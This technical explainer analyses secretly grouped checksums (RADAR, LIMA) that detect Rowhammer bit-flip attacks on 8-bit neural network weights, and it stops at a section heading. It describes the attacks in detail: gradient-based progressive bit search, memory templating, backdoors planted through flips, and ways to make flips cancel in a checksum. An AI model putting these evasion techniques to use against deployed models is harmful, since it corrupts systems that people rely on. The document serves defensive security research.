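# Secretly grouped checksums for detecting bit flips in neural network weights

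## Which weight bits attackers flip, and what a check can assume

A trained neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs. The computer running the network keeps the weights in main memory, and anyone who can change them there can change the network's behaviour. In a bit-flip attack, an attacker changes chosen bits of the stored weights from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. About a dozen well-chosen flips among tens of millions of bits can make a good image classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

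A secretly grouped checksum defends against this attack. The defender sorts the weights into groups by a secret rule, adds up each group and keeps two or three bits of the sum as a reference. The computer recomputes those bits while the network is in use. A mismatch means that some weight in the group has changed, and the computer can then set the whole group to zero. The two main designs date from 2021. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues) stores the reference bits in protected memory on the processor chip, while *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)* (Hosseini, Liu and colleagues) hides them in the weights themselves.

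A checksum of two or three bits cannot detect every possible change to a group of several hundred weights. The method relies on a pattern in damaging flips, which comes partly from how computers store small integers and partly from how attackers search for targets.

### Eight-bit weights

Training usually produces weights as floating-point numbers. To save memory and time, engineers often quantize them, which means rounding each weight to one of a small set of evenly spaced levels that fits in 8 bits. In the networks that Rakin, He and Fan, in *Bit-Flip Attack*, attacked in 2019, each layer has its own step size Δ, equal to the layer's largest weight divided by 127. Memory holds only the number of steps, as a signed integer in a format called two's complement. If the eight bits are b7 down to b0, the stored weight is

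w/Δ = −128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0

The highest-order bit, b7, is the most significant bit (MSB). It is also the sign bit, since every negative number has b7 = 1.

A weight of 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit gives 4, flipping b6 gives 69, and flipping the MSB gives −123. A weight of −3, stored as 11111101, becomes 125 when its MSB flips. The size of the change depends only on the bit's position, so an MSB flip moves any weight by 128 steps and a flip of the lowest bit moves it by 1. Because the largest weight in a layer has a magnitude of about 127 steps, a single MSB flip can turn a weight near zero into one of the largest in magnitude.

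Quantization limits the damage a bit flip can do. Rakin and colleagues found that one flip in the top exponent bit of a randomly chosen floating-point weight was enough to ruin the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. A flip cannot push an 8-bit weight outside its range, so an attacker needs several well-chosen flips.

### Rowhammer

Attackers usually flip the bits with Rowhammer. Main memory is made of DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row of cells every few tens of milliseconds. Reading a row requires activating it, and each activation slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program activates the same rows often enough between two refreshes, cells in a neighbouring row lose their charge and their bits flip. The program doesn't need permission to read or write that neighbouring row. The retrospective *RowHammer*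 (2019) describes tests in which 110 of 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 had such errors. Newer memory has needed fewer activations. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measured thresholds of 139,000 activations for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for the low-power LPDDR4.

Rowhammer can flip bits only in weak memory cells, whose positions are mostly fixed and differ from one module to the next. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) worked around this by first hammering their own memory to map its weak cells, which took about five hours for each bank of the chip. They then searched for damaging weight bits that could line up with a weak cell, and steered the operating system into placing the right pages of the victim's weight file there. Finally, they hammered the rows on both sides of the targeted cells. Their search allowed one flip per 4-kilobyte page,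 which holds 4,096 weights.

The last stage took 66 seconds when Yao and colleagues flipped 13 bits in a VGG-16 classifier with 8-bit weights, on a desktop Intel processor with DDR3 memory. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, fell from 93.24% to 10.82%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

### Progressive bit search

Which bits flip matters far more than how many. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. With 13 chosen flips, out of 93 million bits, they took the same network from 69.8% to 0.1% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found the 13 with progressive bit search, which picks one bit at a time:

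1. Take a small batch of inputs (128 or 256 images in their experiments) and record the clean network's outputs as the targets. The attacker needs no correct labels.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit. The loss measures how far the outputs lie from the targets, and the gradient estimates how much a change in each bit would raise or lower it.
3. In one layer, take the bit with the largest absolute gradient. Flip it if the flip should raise the loss, run the batch again, note the new loss and restore the bit.
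4. Do the same in every other layer.
5. Compare the recorded losses and flip, this time for good, the candidate that gave the highest one.
6. Return to step 2 with the damaged network, and stop when accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing.

The two's complement formula explains why this search favours the MSB. By the chain rule, the gradient for a bit equals the gradient for its weight multiplied by the bit's place value. Within any one weight, the MSB's gradient is therefore twice as large as b6's and 128 times as large as b0's.

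Flipping the MSB is not always the most harmful choice, because it can move the weight in the wrong direction for the attacker. For example, if a weight is positive and raising it would increase the loss, flipping its MSB from 0 to 1 would only lower it. The most harmful flip may then be changing b6 from 0 to 1, which adds 64.

### Bit position, weight size and scatter

Li and colleagues based RADAR on a count of the bits the search picks. They ran the search 100 times on each of two 8-bit classifiers, with 10 flips per run, for a total of 1,000 flips per network. On average, ten flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 from above 90% to 18.01%, and that of ResNet-18 on ImageNet from around 70% to 0.18%.

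| Flips counted by Li and colleagues | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MSB, from 0 to 1 | 334 | 16 |
| MSB, from 1 to 0 | 666 | 897 |
| Any other bit | 0 | 87 |
| Weight between −32 and 32 before the flip | 844 | 936 |
| Weight outside that range | 156 | 43 |

All 1,000 flips on ResNet-20 hit an MSB, and so did 913 of the 1,000 on ResNet-18. Li and colleagues conclude that the search "always" chooses the MSB, which is too strong for ResNet-18. The 87 exceptions look like the wrong-way case just described. The published counts for ResNet-18 list 103 flips on positive weights, which equals the 87 exceptions plus the 16 MSB flips from 0 to 1.

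Hosseini and colleagues made a similar count on three 8-bit models: GoogLeNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. More than 95% of the flips were in the top two bits, b7 and b6. They also ran a stealthier attack on ResNet-18 that makes the model misclassify images of one class as another while affecting other images as little as possible. Almost all of its flips were in the same two bits. A check on the top two bits will therefore cover nearly all the flips made by an unmodified search. A check on the MSB alone would have missed up to 87 of the 1,000 flips on ResNet-18.

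Most of the targeted weights lay between −32 and 32, and an MSB flip sends such a weight toward one end of the range. (The size counts for ResNet-18 add up to 979, not 1,000, but the gap is too small to affect the pattern.) This does not prove that the search prefers small weights, because most weights in a trained network are small anyway, and an MSB flip moves a large weight by the same 128 steps. Either way, the original value was probably close to zero, so zero is a reasonable replacement for a corrupted weight.

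Li and colleagues also measured how scattered an attack's flips were. They divided the weights into groups of G and counted how often two or more flips fell into the same group. This was rare with small groups, and the proportion rose faster than G. Scatter helps a checksum because a single MSB flip always shifts its group's sum by 128, whereas two flips in opposite directions can cancel out.

Flips are less evenly spread across whole layers. Yao and colleagues found them concentrated in the first and last few layers, with about half of the 13 flips in VGG-16 near the front and all three flips that ruined the smaller VGG-11 in its last three layers. The targeted layers vary between attacks, though, so a check can't save computation by guarding only a few. In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-20 three times with 20 flips, changing only the batch of images used to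 search for bits. Each attack concentrated on a few layers, but no layer received a flip in all three. Guarding individual bits is no more effective. When Yao and colleagues repeated the search on VGG-16 for ten rounds, each time excluding the bits already found, the later rounds did about as much damage as the first. A check therefore has to cover every weight, so its overhead per weight must be very low.

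All of these counts come from image classifiers attacked with one family of search algorithms, and all but the *NeuroPots* trial date from 2019 to 2021. Attacks have since extended to chatbots, as CNN reported (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). Some newer attacks also start from the memory chip rather than the network. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) maps the flips that a particular DRAM chip will produce and arranges the weights on it so that those flips together create a backdoor, a hidden misbehaviour set off by a trigger in the input. On three DDR4 chips, the backdoor worked on close to 90% of triggered images, while accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. An attacker limited to the flips a chip can produce is less free to choose MSBs, so the older percentages may not hold for these attacks.

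### The threat model

In RADAR's threat model, the attacker has the network's architecture and all its weights, either because the owner deployed a public model or because signals such as power use leaked them. The attacker also has a small dataset resembling the training data, which is enough to compute gradients, and knows that the defender uses a checksum.

RADAR hides from the attacker which weights share a group. It also hides the mask key, the secret bits that decide which weights the defender negates before adding up a group. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can neither read nor alter this information or the reference signatures, the bits kept from the clean model for comparison. All of it is stored on the processor chip, in memory that is not DRAM and that Rowhammer does not reach. LIMA stores no separate signatures, but it also relies on a secret grouping.

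Li and colleagues also assume that each flip takes time and effort, so the attacker stops once accuracy has collapsed. Yao and colleagues describe an attacker who runs a program without special privileges on the same machine as the victim, as a customer of a shared cloud service might, and who leaves the operating system intact. An attacker who knows the general scheme can still adapt, for instance by not flipping the most significant bit (MSB).

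Hardware research in 2026 has made the assumption about the operating system harder to defend. Nvidia had advised owners of its graphics processors (GPUs) to guard against Rowhammer by turning on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits. Researchers at the University of Toronto then built GPUThor, an attack that gets past this protection. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), they used it to go from an unprivileged GPU program to full administrator ("root") control of the host machine. An attacker with that control could simply switch off the code that computes the checksum. Li and colleagues explicitly rule this case out. Liu and colleagues, whose *NeuroPots* defence also uses checksums, likewise assume that the attacker can't reach the detector. They suggest keeping the backup weights used in repair in a trusted execution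 environment, a part of the processor walled off from the operating system. A defender who expects attacks like GPUThor needs some isolation of this kind to use a checksum at all.

### When the check has to run

Software commonly verifies a file once, when it loads. That would not stop a bit-flip attack, because the attacker flips the bits after that check. Repeating the check at intervals helps only in part. If an attack takes about a minute and the check runs once an hour, a ruined model could keep producing answers for most of that hour. The owner also can't count on finding evidence later, because the flipped bits generally disappear when the machine restarts.

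RADAR therefore checks a layer's weights just before the layer uses them. The processor copies the weights from DRAM into on-chip memory, and RADAR recomputes their signatures. The layer then computes with the same copy that was checked, which Rowhammer cannot alter because it is on the chip. If a bit flips in DRAM after the check, the change will show up the next time the processor loads that weight.

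LIMA checks weights between inferences, at intervals the user chooses, so a flip in a group that has already been checked goes undetected until the next round. Until then, the network's answers may be computed from corrupted weights. RADAR avoids this delay, but adds the check's computation to every inference.

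## Computing and checking a group signature

Ordinary checksums add up a block of data and are popular because they are simple. But Koopman warns in *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms* (2023) that they are inherently insecure and suitable only for detecting accidental errors. Someone who knows which numbers go into a sum can change two of them so that the total stays the same.

RADAR guards against this by keeping its grouping and mask key secret. It also keeps only two bits of each total, compared with eight or more for an ordinary checksum.

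### The procedure

RADAR treats each layer separately. Before deployment, the owner takes the clean weights of a layer and does the following:

1. Interleave the weights, so that weights far apart in memory come together.
2. Cut the interleaved list into groups of G weights.
3. Go through each group alongside the mask key and negate every weight whose key bit is 0.
4. Add up the group. Call the total M.
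5. Keep two bits of M as the signature: S_A = floor(M/256) mod 2 and S_B = floor(M/128) mod 2.
6. Store the signatures on the processor chip as the reference.

While the network is in use, the processor repeats steps 1 to 5 on the weights it loads from DRAM and compares the results with the reference. RADAR flags any group whose two signatures differ. In pseudocode:

```
signatures(weights, G, key):
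    pad weights with zeros to a multiple of G
    N = length(weights) / G              # number of groups
    for k = 0 to N-1:
        M = 0
        for t = 0 to G-1:
            w = weights[k + N*t]         # every N-th weight, from k on
            if next_bit(key) == 0: w = -w
            M = M + w
        S[k] = (floor(M/256) mod 2, floor(M/128) mod 2)
    return S

once, on the clean layer:
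    reference = signatures(clean_weights, G, key)
each time the layer loads:
    fresh = signatures(loaded_weights, G, key)
    flag every group k where fresh[k] != reference[k]
```

The reordering and negation happen only in this calculation, so the weights in memory keep their places and signs, and the layer uses them as usual. The stored weights are integers, so the addition is exact and an unchanged group always gives the same signature. The check therefore raises no false alarms. A mismatch means that at least one weight in the group has changed, but it doesn't show which ones or how many.

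Ordinary checksums usually travel with the data they protect, so an error can damage the check value too. On-chip storage spares RADAR that problem.

Researchers still use the original signature rule. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes a different defence for language models and compares it with RADAR, using that rule and groups of 512 weights for RADAR.

### The two signature bits

Suppose a group holds the four weights 12, −7, 30 and −20, and the key bits for them are 1, 1, 0, 0. The last two weights change sign, so

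M = 12 + (−7) − 30 − (−20) = −5

The floor function rounds down, so floor(−5/256) and floor(−5/128) both equal −1. Because −1 is odd, it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, so both bits are 1 and the reference signature is 11. The table shows what happens when an attacker flips the MSBs of some of these weights.

| Weights hit | New values | M | Signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −5 | 11 | Reference |
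| −7 | 121 | 123 | 00 | Caught |
| 12 and −20 | −116 and 108 | −261 | 01 | Caught |
| 12 and −7 | −116 and 121 | −5 | 11 | Missed |

S_B is the bit of M worth 128, so a single MSB flip, which moves M up or down by 128, always changes it. A second flip changes it back, and a third changes it again. S_B therefore detects any odd number of MSB flips but misses any even number. It behaves like a parity bit, which records whether data contains an odd or even number of ones.

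S_A is the next bit up, worth 256. If two flips change M in the same direction, M changes by 256 and S_A flips. The check therefore detects the flips of 12 and −20, which leave S_B at 1 but change S_A from 1 to 0. If two flips change M in opposite directions, as with 12 and −7, M stays the same and no signature computed from it could detect them.

The two bits can be read as one number from 0 to 3. Each MSB flip that raises M adds 1 to this number, and each flip that lowers M subtracts 1, wrapping around between 3 and 0. RADAR misses a set of MSB flips only when the number of flips that raise M minus the number that lower it is 0 or a multiple of 4. For example, four flips in the same direction go undetected because they change M by 512.

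S_A fixes an old weakness of addition checksums. A program that adds bytes in an 8-bit register discards any carry out of the top bit. Plummer (1978), in *TCP Checksum Function Design*, pointed out that an even number of ones could therefore appear or vanish in the top position without changing the total. The one's complement addition used for Internet packets avoided this problem by adding the carry back in at the lowest bit. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015), in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms to Ensure Critical Data Integrity*, describe the same weakness in their review of error checks for aviation.

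Bit-flip attacks mainly target the most significant bit (MSB) of a weight, whereas random errors are no more likely to affect that bit than any other. A plain eight-bit sum is weakest at the MSB because it misses every pair of MSB flips in a group. RADAR's signature has only two bits, but it catches the pairs in which both flips change the sum in the same direction.

Hardware can compute the formula without division by reading two adjacent bits of M and dropping the rest. Bits above the one worth 256 don't affect the signature, so a 16-bit register can sum a group of any size and ignore overflow.

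Software needs more care with rounding because integer division in C rounds toward zero, so −5/128 gives 0 instead of −1. In the example, the clean group would then get the signature 00, the same as after the flip of −7, and the check would miss this single MSB flip. Reading the bits directly avoids this problem. A program should also widen each weight before negating it, because a stored 0 becomes −128 when its MSB flips, and +128 doesn't fit in a signed eight-bit integer.

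### What the mask does

Without a mask, cancelling pairs are easy to find. The attacker picks a positive and a negative weight in the same group and flips both MSBs, which lowers one weight by 128 and raises the other by 128. For example, flipping the MSBs of 12 and −20 leaves their group's plain sum unchanged at 15. With the mask, −20 enters the sum with its sign reversed, so both flips lower M and the check detects them.

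The mask does not make cancelling pairs any rarer, though. Four weights form six pairs, and this is what the check does when an attacker flips both MSBs of each pair:

| Pair | Plain sum | Masked sum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and −7 | Missed | Missed |
| 12 and 30 | Caught | Missed |
| 12 and −20 | Missed | Caught |
| −7 and 30 | Missed | Caught |
| −7 and −20 | Caught | Missed |
| 30 and −20 | Missed | Missed |

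Both versions miss four pairs out of six. The attacker can tell which four from the signs of the weights if the sum is plain, but would also need the key if it is masked.

The mask can make detection worse against an attacker who doesn't try to evade the check. Of the 913 MSB flips that Li and colleagues counted on ResNet-18, 897 went from 1 to 0. Almost any two of these flips in the same group would shift an unmasked sum in the same direction, so S_A would detect them. A random mask reverses the effect of about half the flips, so about half of such pairs cancel. This loss is small as long as two flips seldom land in the same group. The mask protects against an attacker who knows about the checksum and would otherwise choose pairs that cancel.

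Li and colleagues use a different 16-bit key for each layer. They consider its 65,536 possible values secure enough, but whether they are depends on what the attacker can test. Their pseudocode takes a new key bit for every weight, and they don't explain what happens after the sixteenth. Presumably the key repeats. A group of 512 weights would then use it 32 times, and weights 16 places apart in the group would always get the same sign.

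Engineers usually guard against cancelling errors with a Fletcher checksum, which keeps a second running sum in which earlier values have larger multipliers. Two opposite changes at different positions then no longer cancel. According to Koopman, the 16-bit version detects every two-bit error in up to 254 bytes of data. At that length, it needs about 16 times as much check storage per weight as RADAR with groups of 512. It also wouldn't stop a deliberate attacker, because the multipliers are public. Flips at four neighbouring positions can cancel in both sums if the outer two increase their values and the inner two decrease theirs.

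### Interleaving

The signature is most reliable when a group contains no more than one flip. Interleaving makes this more likely when an attacker's flips lie close together, because it puts neighbouring weights in different groups. Communication engineers have long used the same technique against bursts of errors, which damage many neighbouring bits at once.

Li and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a layer of 128 weights in 8 groups of 16:

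```
group 0:   0    8   16   24  ...  120
group 1:   1    9   17   25  ...  121
   ...
group 7:   7   15   23   31  ...  127
```

Two weights share a group only if their locations differ by a multiple of 8, so any eight consecutive weights fall into eight different groups. The reference signatures for the whole layer take up 16 bits.

Anyone implementing RADAR from the paper will find that it defines N inconsistently. The general formula assigns to group k the locations k + N_W × l, where k runs from 0 to N_W − 1 and l from 0 to N − 1. This makes N_W both the number of groups and the stride (the distance between members of a group), while N is the number of weights in a group. The 128-weight example uses the symbols the same way, with N_W = 8 and N = 16. However, the sentence introducing the formula and the paper's pseudocode both call N the number of groups. The pseudocode given earlier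 in this section follows the example, with a stride equal to the number of groups.

The difference matters because Li and colleagues set N_W equal to G in their experiments. The number of groups equals G only in a layer of G × G weights, so in other layers the formula would produce groups of the wrong size. Their pseudocode avoids this by reordering the layer with the chosen stride and then cutting the result into runs of G.

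That works in a large layer but can fail in a small one. Four of ResNet-18's layers have 36,864 weights each. With a stride of 512, the reordering collects only 72 weights before it reaches the end of such a layer and starts again from location 1. A run of 512 weights then includes locations 0 to 7, which are adjacent in memory. A stride equal to the number of groups avoids this in any layer with more than one group.

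Li and colleagues also add an offset of 3 in all their experiments without defining it. It may lengthen the stride to G + 3 or shift where each pass begins. Either way, they tested a fixed, regular pattern, not a random shuffle. They suggest keeping the stride secret and varying it between layers, but this leaves an attacker far fewer possibilities to try than a shuffle would.

The more recent *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) does shuffle the weights, using a secret key to generate a random permutation of the protected weights in each layer. The permutation sends weight i to position π(i), which places it in group floor(π(i)/G). Each group then gets an error-correcting code, which can repair a limited number of wrong bits rather than only detecting errors.

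Rahaman and colleagues compared this layout with side-by-side groups in six settings, using the same 500 flips from a progressive bit search each time. With side-by-side groups, between 9 and 49 groups had more errors than the code could repair. Shuffling left no such groups in five of the six settings and reduced the largest number of errors in a group to two or three. A code that can repair four errors can handle that, but RADAR would have less margin because two flips in the same group can cancel. However, Li and colleagues used only 10 flips in a typical attack, and fewer flips are less likely to land in the same group.

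Whether interleaving helps also depends on where the attacker can flip bits. The Rowhammer attack by Yao and colleagues allowed only one flip in each 4-kilobyte page of memory. A group of 512 adjacent weights usually lies within a single page, so that attack would almost never hit the same group twice. An interleaved group with a stride of 512 draws its weights from 64 pages and could receive several flips, though with a dozen or so flips spread over thousands of groups, this would still be rare. Interleaving is therefore mainly useful against an attacker who can flip bits in neighbouring weights, either by choice or because the most sensitive weights are close together.

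Addition gives the same total in any order, so the processor can add weights as they arrive, but it can't finish a group until it has all G members. With interleaving, it must either fetch weights out of sequence or keep many running sums at once, which takes extra time or on-chip memory.

If the number of weights in a layer is not a multiple of G, RADAR pads the layer. Li and colleagues don't specify the padding value, but checksums commonly use zeros, which add nothing to M whether or not the mask negates them. ResNet-18's first layer has 9,408 weights, so with groups of 512 it needs 320 zeros to fill 19 groups. A stride of 19 puts 16 or 17 zeros in each group, whereas grouping adjacent weights would put them all in the last group. The program can supply the zeros during the sum instead of storing them in DRAM, where an attacker could flip their bits.

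### A third bit for flips below the MSB

S_A and S_B reliably detect only MSB flips. Flipping the next bit down, b6, changes M by 64, which may not be enough to cross a multiple of 128. In the four-weight example, flipping b6 of 12 gives 76 and raises M from −5 to 59, so the signature becomes 00 and the check catches the flip. Flipping b6 of 30 gives 94 and lowers M to −69, but the signature is still 11, so the check misses the flip. About half of all single b6 flips would go unnoticed, and flips of lower bits would be missed even more often.

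Li and colleagues therefore describe a variant with a third signature bit:

S_C = floor(M/64) mod 2

For the clean group, floor(−5/64) is −1, so S_C is 1 and the full signature is 111. After the b6 flip of 30, floor(−69/64) is −2, so S_C becomes 0, the signature becomes 110, and the check detects the flip. Any odd number of b6 flips changes S_C, just as any odd number of MSB flips changes S_B. S_C doesn't help detect MSB flips that cancel, because MSB flips change M by multiples of 128, which leaves S_C unchanged.

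The third bit increases signature storage by half. Li and colleagues first argue that the increase isn't worthwhile, because an attacker who flips only b6 needs more flips to do the same damage. On ResNet-20, such an attacker needed about 30 flips to match the damage of 10 MSB flips. Later in the paper, they adopt the third bit to counter an attacker who deliberately avoids the MSB. They report that it detects those flips but give no detection rate.

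A third signature bit would probably also help against an ordinary attack. In RADAR's tests on ResNet-18, 87 of the 1,000 flips hit a bit other than the MSB. If most of those were b6 flips, a two-bit signature would miss about half of them, or about 4% of all flips, which is close to the share that RADAR missed on that network.

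## How group size affects the detection rate

Larger groups need fewer signatures and so take up less protected memory. They also make it more likely that two flips land in the same group, where they can cancel out. How much the detection rate falls depends on what counts as a detection, and published studies use two definitions.

The per-flip detection rate is the share of flipped bits that lie in flagged groups. The attack-level detection rate is the share of attacks in which the check flags at least one group. If an attacker flips ten bits and the check flags groups containing seven of them, the per-flip rate is 70%, but the check has detected the attack.

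A defender who responds to an alarm by reloading the model needs only a high attack-level rate. A defender who instead sets flagged groups to zero needs more than that, because any flip outside those groups stays in the network. When Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 with five flips, its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 5.66%. Removing five flips out of ten could therefore leave the network almost as inaccurate as before.

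### Several MSB flips in one group

The mask key partly determines whether an MSB flip raises or lowers a group's sum M. If the key bits are random and independent, so are the directions of these changes, no matter which bits an attacker without the key flips.

RADAR always catches an odd number of MSB flips in a group. It misses an even number only when the number of upward moves minus the number of downward moves is a multiple of 4.

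Turning one upward move into a downward one changes the difference between the numbers of upward and downward moves by 2. For a fixed even number of flips, whether this difference is a multiple of 4 therefore depends only on whether the number of downward moves is odd or even. Both cases are equally likely, so the check misses any even number of flips in a group with probability 1/2.

That figure depends on the mask. Judging by Li and colleagues' counts, two MSB flips picked at random would cancel in an unmasked sum about 3% of the time on ResNet-18, but 44% on ResNet-20.

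### The chance of missing a whole attack

An attack made up of MSB flips goes undetected only if the check misses the flips in every group they touch. Koopman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to parity bits in their FAA review: a message of several words passes only if each word contains an even number of errors.

Li and colleagues estimated the chance of a complete miss by simulation. The formula below is a new calculation that is not in the RADAR or LIMA paper. It assumes that n MSB flips land independently and at random in N groups of equal size.

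1. Divide each group into two imaginary halves, and toss a coin for each flip to decide which half it goes in. Give each half a parity bit. If the group has an odd number of flips, one half gets an odd number and its parity bit changes. If the group has an even number, both halves get even numbers half the time, and neither parity bit changes. These are the same odds as for the two-bit signature, so N signatures miss an attack exactly as often as 2N parity bits would.
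2. Give each of the 2N halves a random value of +1 or −1. For every flip, take the value of the half it lands in, and multiply these n values together. If every half has an even number of flips, the product is always 1. Otherwise it is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and averages 0. The overall average is therefore the probability of a complete miss.
3. Let K be the number of halves with the value +1. The average value of a randomly chosen half is (K − N)/N, so the average product for n flips is that number to the power n. Averaging over K, with E standing for the average, gives the result:

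```
P(whole attack missed) = E[(K - N)^n] / N^n
K = number of heads in 2N fair coin tosses
```

For two flips, E[(K − N)²] is the variance of K, which is N/2, so the probability of a complete miss is 1/(2N). For any odd n, the probability is zero, because an odd number of flips cannot leave every group with an even number. For larger even n and many groups, it is close to [1 × 3 × 5 × … × (n − 1)] / (2N)^(n/2). Doubling the group size halves N, which makes a complete miss of ten flips up to 32 times as likely.

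Li and colleagues simulated ten random MSB flips in a layer of 512 weights and repeated the trial a million times.

| Group size G | Groups N | Complete misses per million, formula | Complete misses per million, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 23 | 10 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.8 | 1 |

The formula's values and the rates reported by Li and colleagues agree to within about a factor of two. The formula allows two flips to hit the same weight. If all ten flips must hit different weights, its values fall to about 20 and 0.6. Closer agreement would mean little, because Li and colleagues give their rates only as powers of ten and the rate for G = 16 corresponds to a single missed attack.

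They conclude that the risk is even smaller in a full network because its groups contain many more weights. The conclusion is plausible, but the reason is wrong. Larger groups raise the risk in a layer of a given size, and a full network is protected by having more groups. ResNet-18 has about 23,000 groups of 512 weights, and ten flips scattered evenly among them would all escape detection with a probability of about 5 in 10²¹. This figure is far too optimistic for real attacks, which don't scatter their flips evenly.

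Published failure rates for ordinary checksums can't replace this calculation, because they are usually calculated for rare, random errors. At the error rate Koopman uses, a block of about 32,000 bits is roughly 60 times as likely to have one error as two. But a bit-flip attack may flip ten or more bits at once.

### The chance of missing an individual flip

The same assumptions give the per-flip rate. The check can miss a particular MSB flip only if an odd number of the other n − 1 flips share its group, which makes the total even. It then misses them half the time:

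```
P(a given flip missed) = (1 - (1 - 2/N)^(n-1)) / 4
                       ≈ (n - 1) / (2N)   when N is large
```

In the 512-weight layer, the check misses an average of 17% of the ten flips with groups of 32 and 11% with groups of 16, but it almost never misses all ten.

RADAR forms its groups within a layer, so N should be the number of groups in the attacked layer. In *HASHTAG* (2021), Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the progressive attack 50 times on each of several networks and counted the flips in each layer. The layer with the most flips received no more than about five on average. The table applies the two formulas to four MSB flips in a ResNet-18 layer with 36,864 weights.

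| Group size G | Groups in the layer | Share of flips missed | Complete misses per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 288 | 0.5% | 9 |
| 256 | 144 | 1.0% | 36 |
| 512 | 72 | 2.0% | 144 |
| 1,024 | 36 | 3.9% | 573 |

Doubling the group size G roughly doubles the share of flips missed and makes a complete miss about four times as likely. A complete miss is even rarer if the attack also hits other layers, because the check has to miss the flips in all of them.

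Detection is weakest in very small layers. ResNet-18's first layer has only 19 groups of 512 weights, so two MSB flips there would go undetected with a probability of 1 in 38. Because such layers contain so few weights, a defender could use smaller groups in them with almost no added overhead.

### Flips below the MSB

Group size matters much less for a single flip below the MSB. Flipping bit j changes M by 2^j, and RADAR's signature changes only if this moves M across a multiple of 128.

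Suppose the remainder of M after division by 128 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 127. An increase of 64 then crosses a multiple of 128 for 64 of the 128 possible remainders, and an increase of 32 does so for 32 of them. In general, the check catches a single flip of bit j with probability 2^(j−7), which is 50% for b6, 25% for b5 and less than 1% for b0.

The remainders are less evenly spread in a small group of small weights, where M tends to stay near zero. Zero is a multiple of 128, so small changes in M cross it more often than the formula predicts.

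Rahaman and colleagues measured the same halving in a related check. They gave secret signs to the weights in each group of 16 neighbours, added them up and kept only the bit of the sum worth 64. RADAR's S_B is the next bit up, worth 128, so b6 in their check corresponds to the MSB in RADAR. They injected 8,774 faults for each bit position, one per group.

| Bit flipped in RADAR | Expected detection | Matching bit in Rahaman and colleagues' check | Measured detection |
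|---|---|---|---|
| b7 (MSB) | 100% | b6 | 100% |
| b6 | 50% | b5 | 50.4% |
| b5 | 25% | b4 | 23.4% |
| b4 | 12.5% | b3 | 11.3% |
| b3 | 6.3% | b2 | 6.1% |
| b2 | 3.1% | b1 | 2.9% |
| b1 | 1.6% | b0 | 1.4% |

Their check missed every MSB flip, for the same reason that RADAR's optional third bit, S_C, would miss them if used alone. Rahaman and colleagues therefore preferred a different design.

### RADAR's measured rates

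Li and colleagues ran 100 ten-flip attacks on each network and reported the average number of flips detected, which is a per-flip rate.

The experiments on ResNet-20 used group sizes from 4 to 64. Without interleaving, the checksums detected nearly all ten bit flips when the groups were small, but only about seven when each group had 64 weights. Interleaving improved detection in the larger groups.

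Chance alone can't explain why the check missed three of the ten flips. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, or some 4,200 groups of 64. If the ten flips were spread randomly among these groups, the check would miss only about 0.1% of them. To miss 30% with a random mask, about 60% of the flips would have to be in groups with an even number of flips. The search must therefore have picked many weights close together, even though Li and colleagues describe its targets as scattered.

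The group sizes tested on ResNet-18 ranged from 64 to 1,024. With interleaving, the check still detected about 9.5 out of 10 flips in the largest groups. The main reported detection rate for the network is 96.1%.

The flips that the two-bit signature missed were probably mostly b6 flips. That would explain why the detection rate hardly depends on group size, since a lone b6 flip is about as hard to detect in a group of 64 as in a group of 1,024. Adding the third signature bit should then help more than making the groups smaller.

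### LIMA's measured rates

Hosseini and colleagues report both rates for LIMA, which hides its check in the lowest bits of the weights. They call a whole attack a "chain" and an individual flip a "single". They attacked each network 20 times at each of three group sizes, continuing each attack until accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Small groups had 7 to 9 weights, medium groups 32 to 49 and large groups 128 to 147, depending on the layer type.

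They also tested their stealthier attack, which targets a single class of images, on ResNet-18. Each attack stopped once the network mislabeled at least 98% of the images in that class.

| Attack | Average flips per attack | Flips detected, small groups | Medium groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 to 6.9 | 99.5% | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 10.9 to 12.9 | 90.2% | 77.5% | 70.5% |
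| VGG-16 | 38.0 to 54.8 | 78.3% | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-18, targeted | 11.7 to 11.9 | 98.3% | 94.4% | 81.9% |

LIMA detected all 20 attacks in each of the 12 settings. A check that missed 14% of attacks would still detect 20 out of 20 about one time in 20, so a Single setting's result doesn't prove that LIMA catches every attack. The nine untargeted settings provide stronger evidence, because LIMA detected all 180 attacks across them. However, Hosseini and colleagues reused the same 20 random seeds in each setting, so the 180 attacks aren't fully independent.

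Stopping early does not help an attacker avoid detection. Hosseini and colleagues ended some attacks on ResNet-18 when its accuracy had fallen to 50%, and LIMA detected all of these attacks, even with large groups. Most of the missed flips came after accuracy had dropped below 20%. The first few flips usually land in different groups, so they don't cancel each other out.

### Why LIMA misses more individual flips

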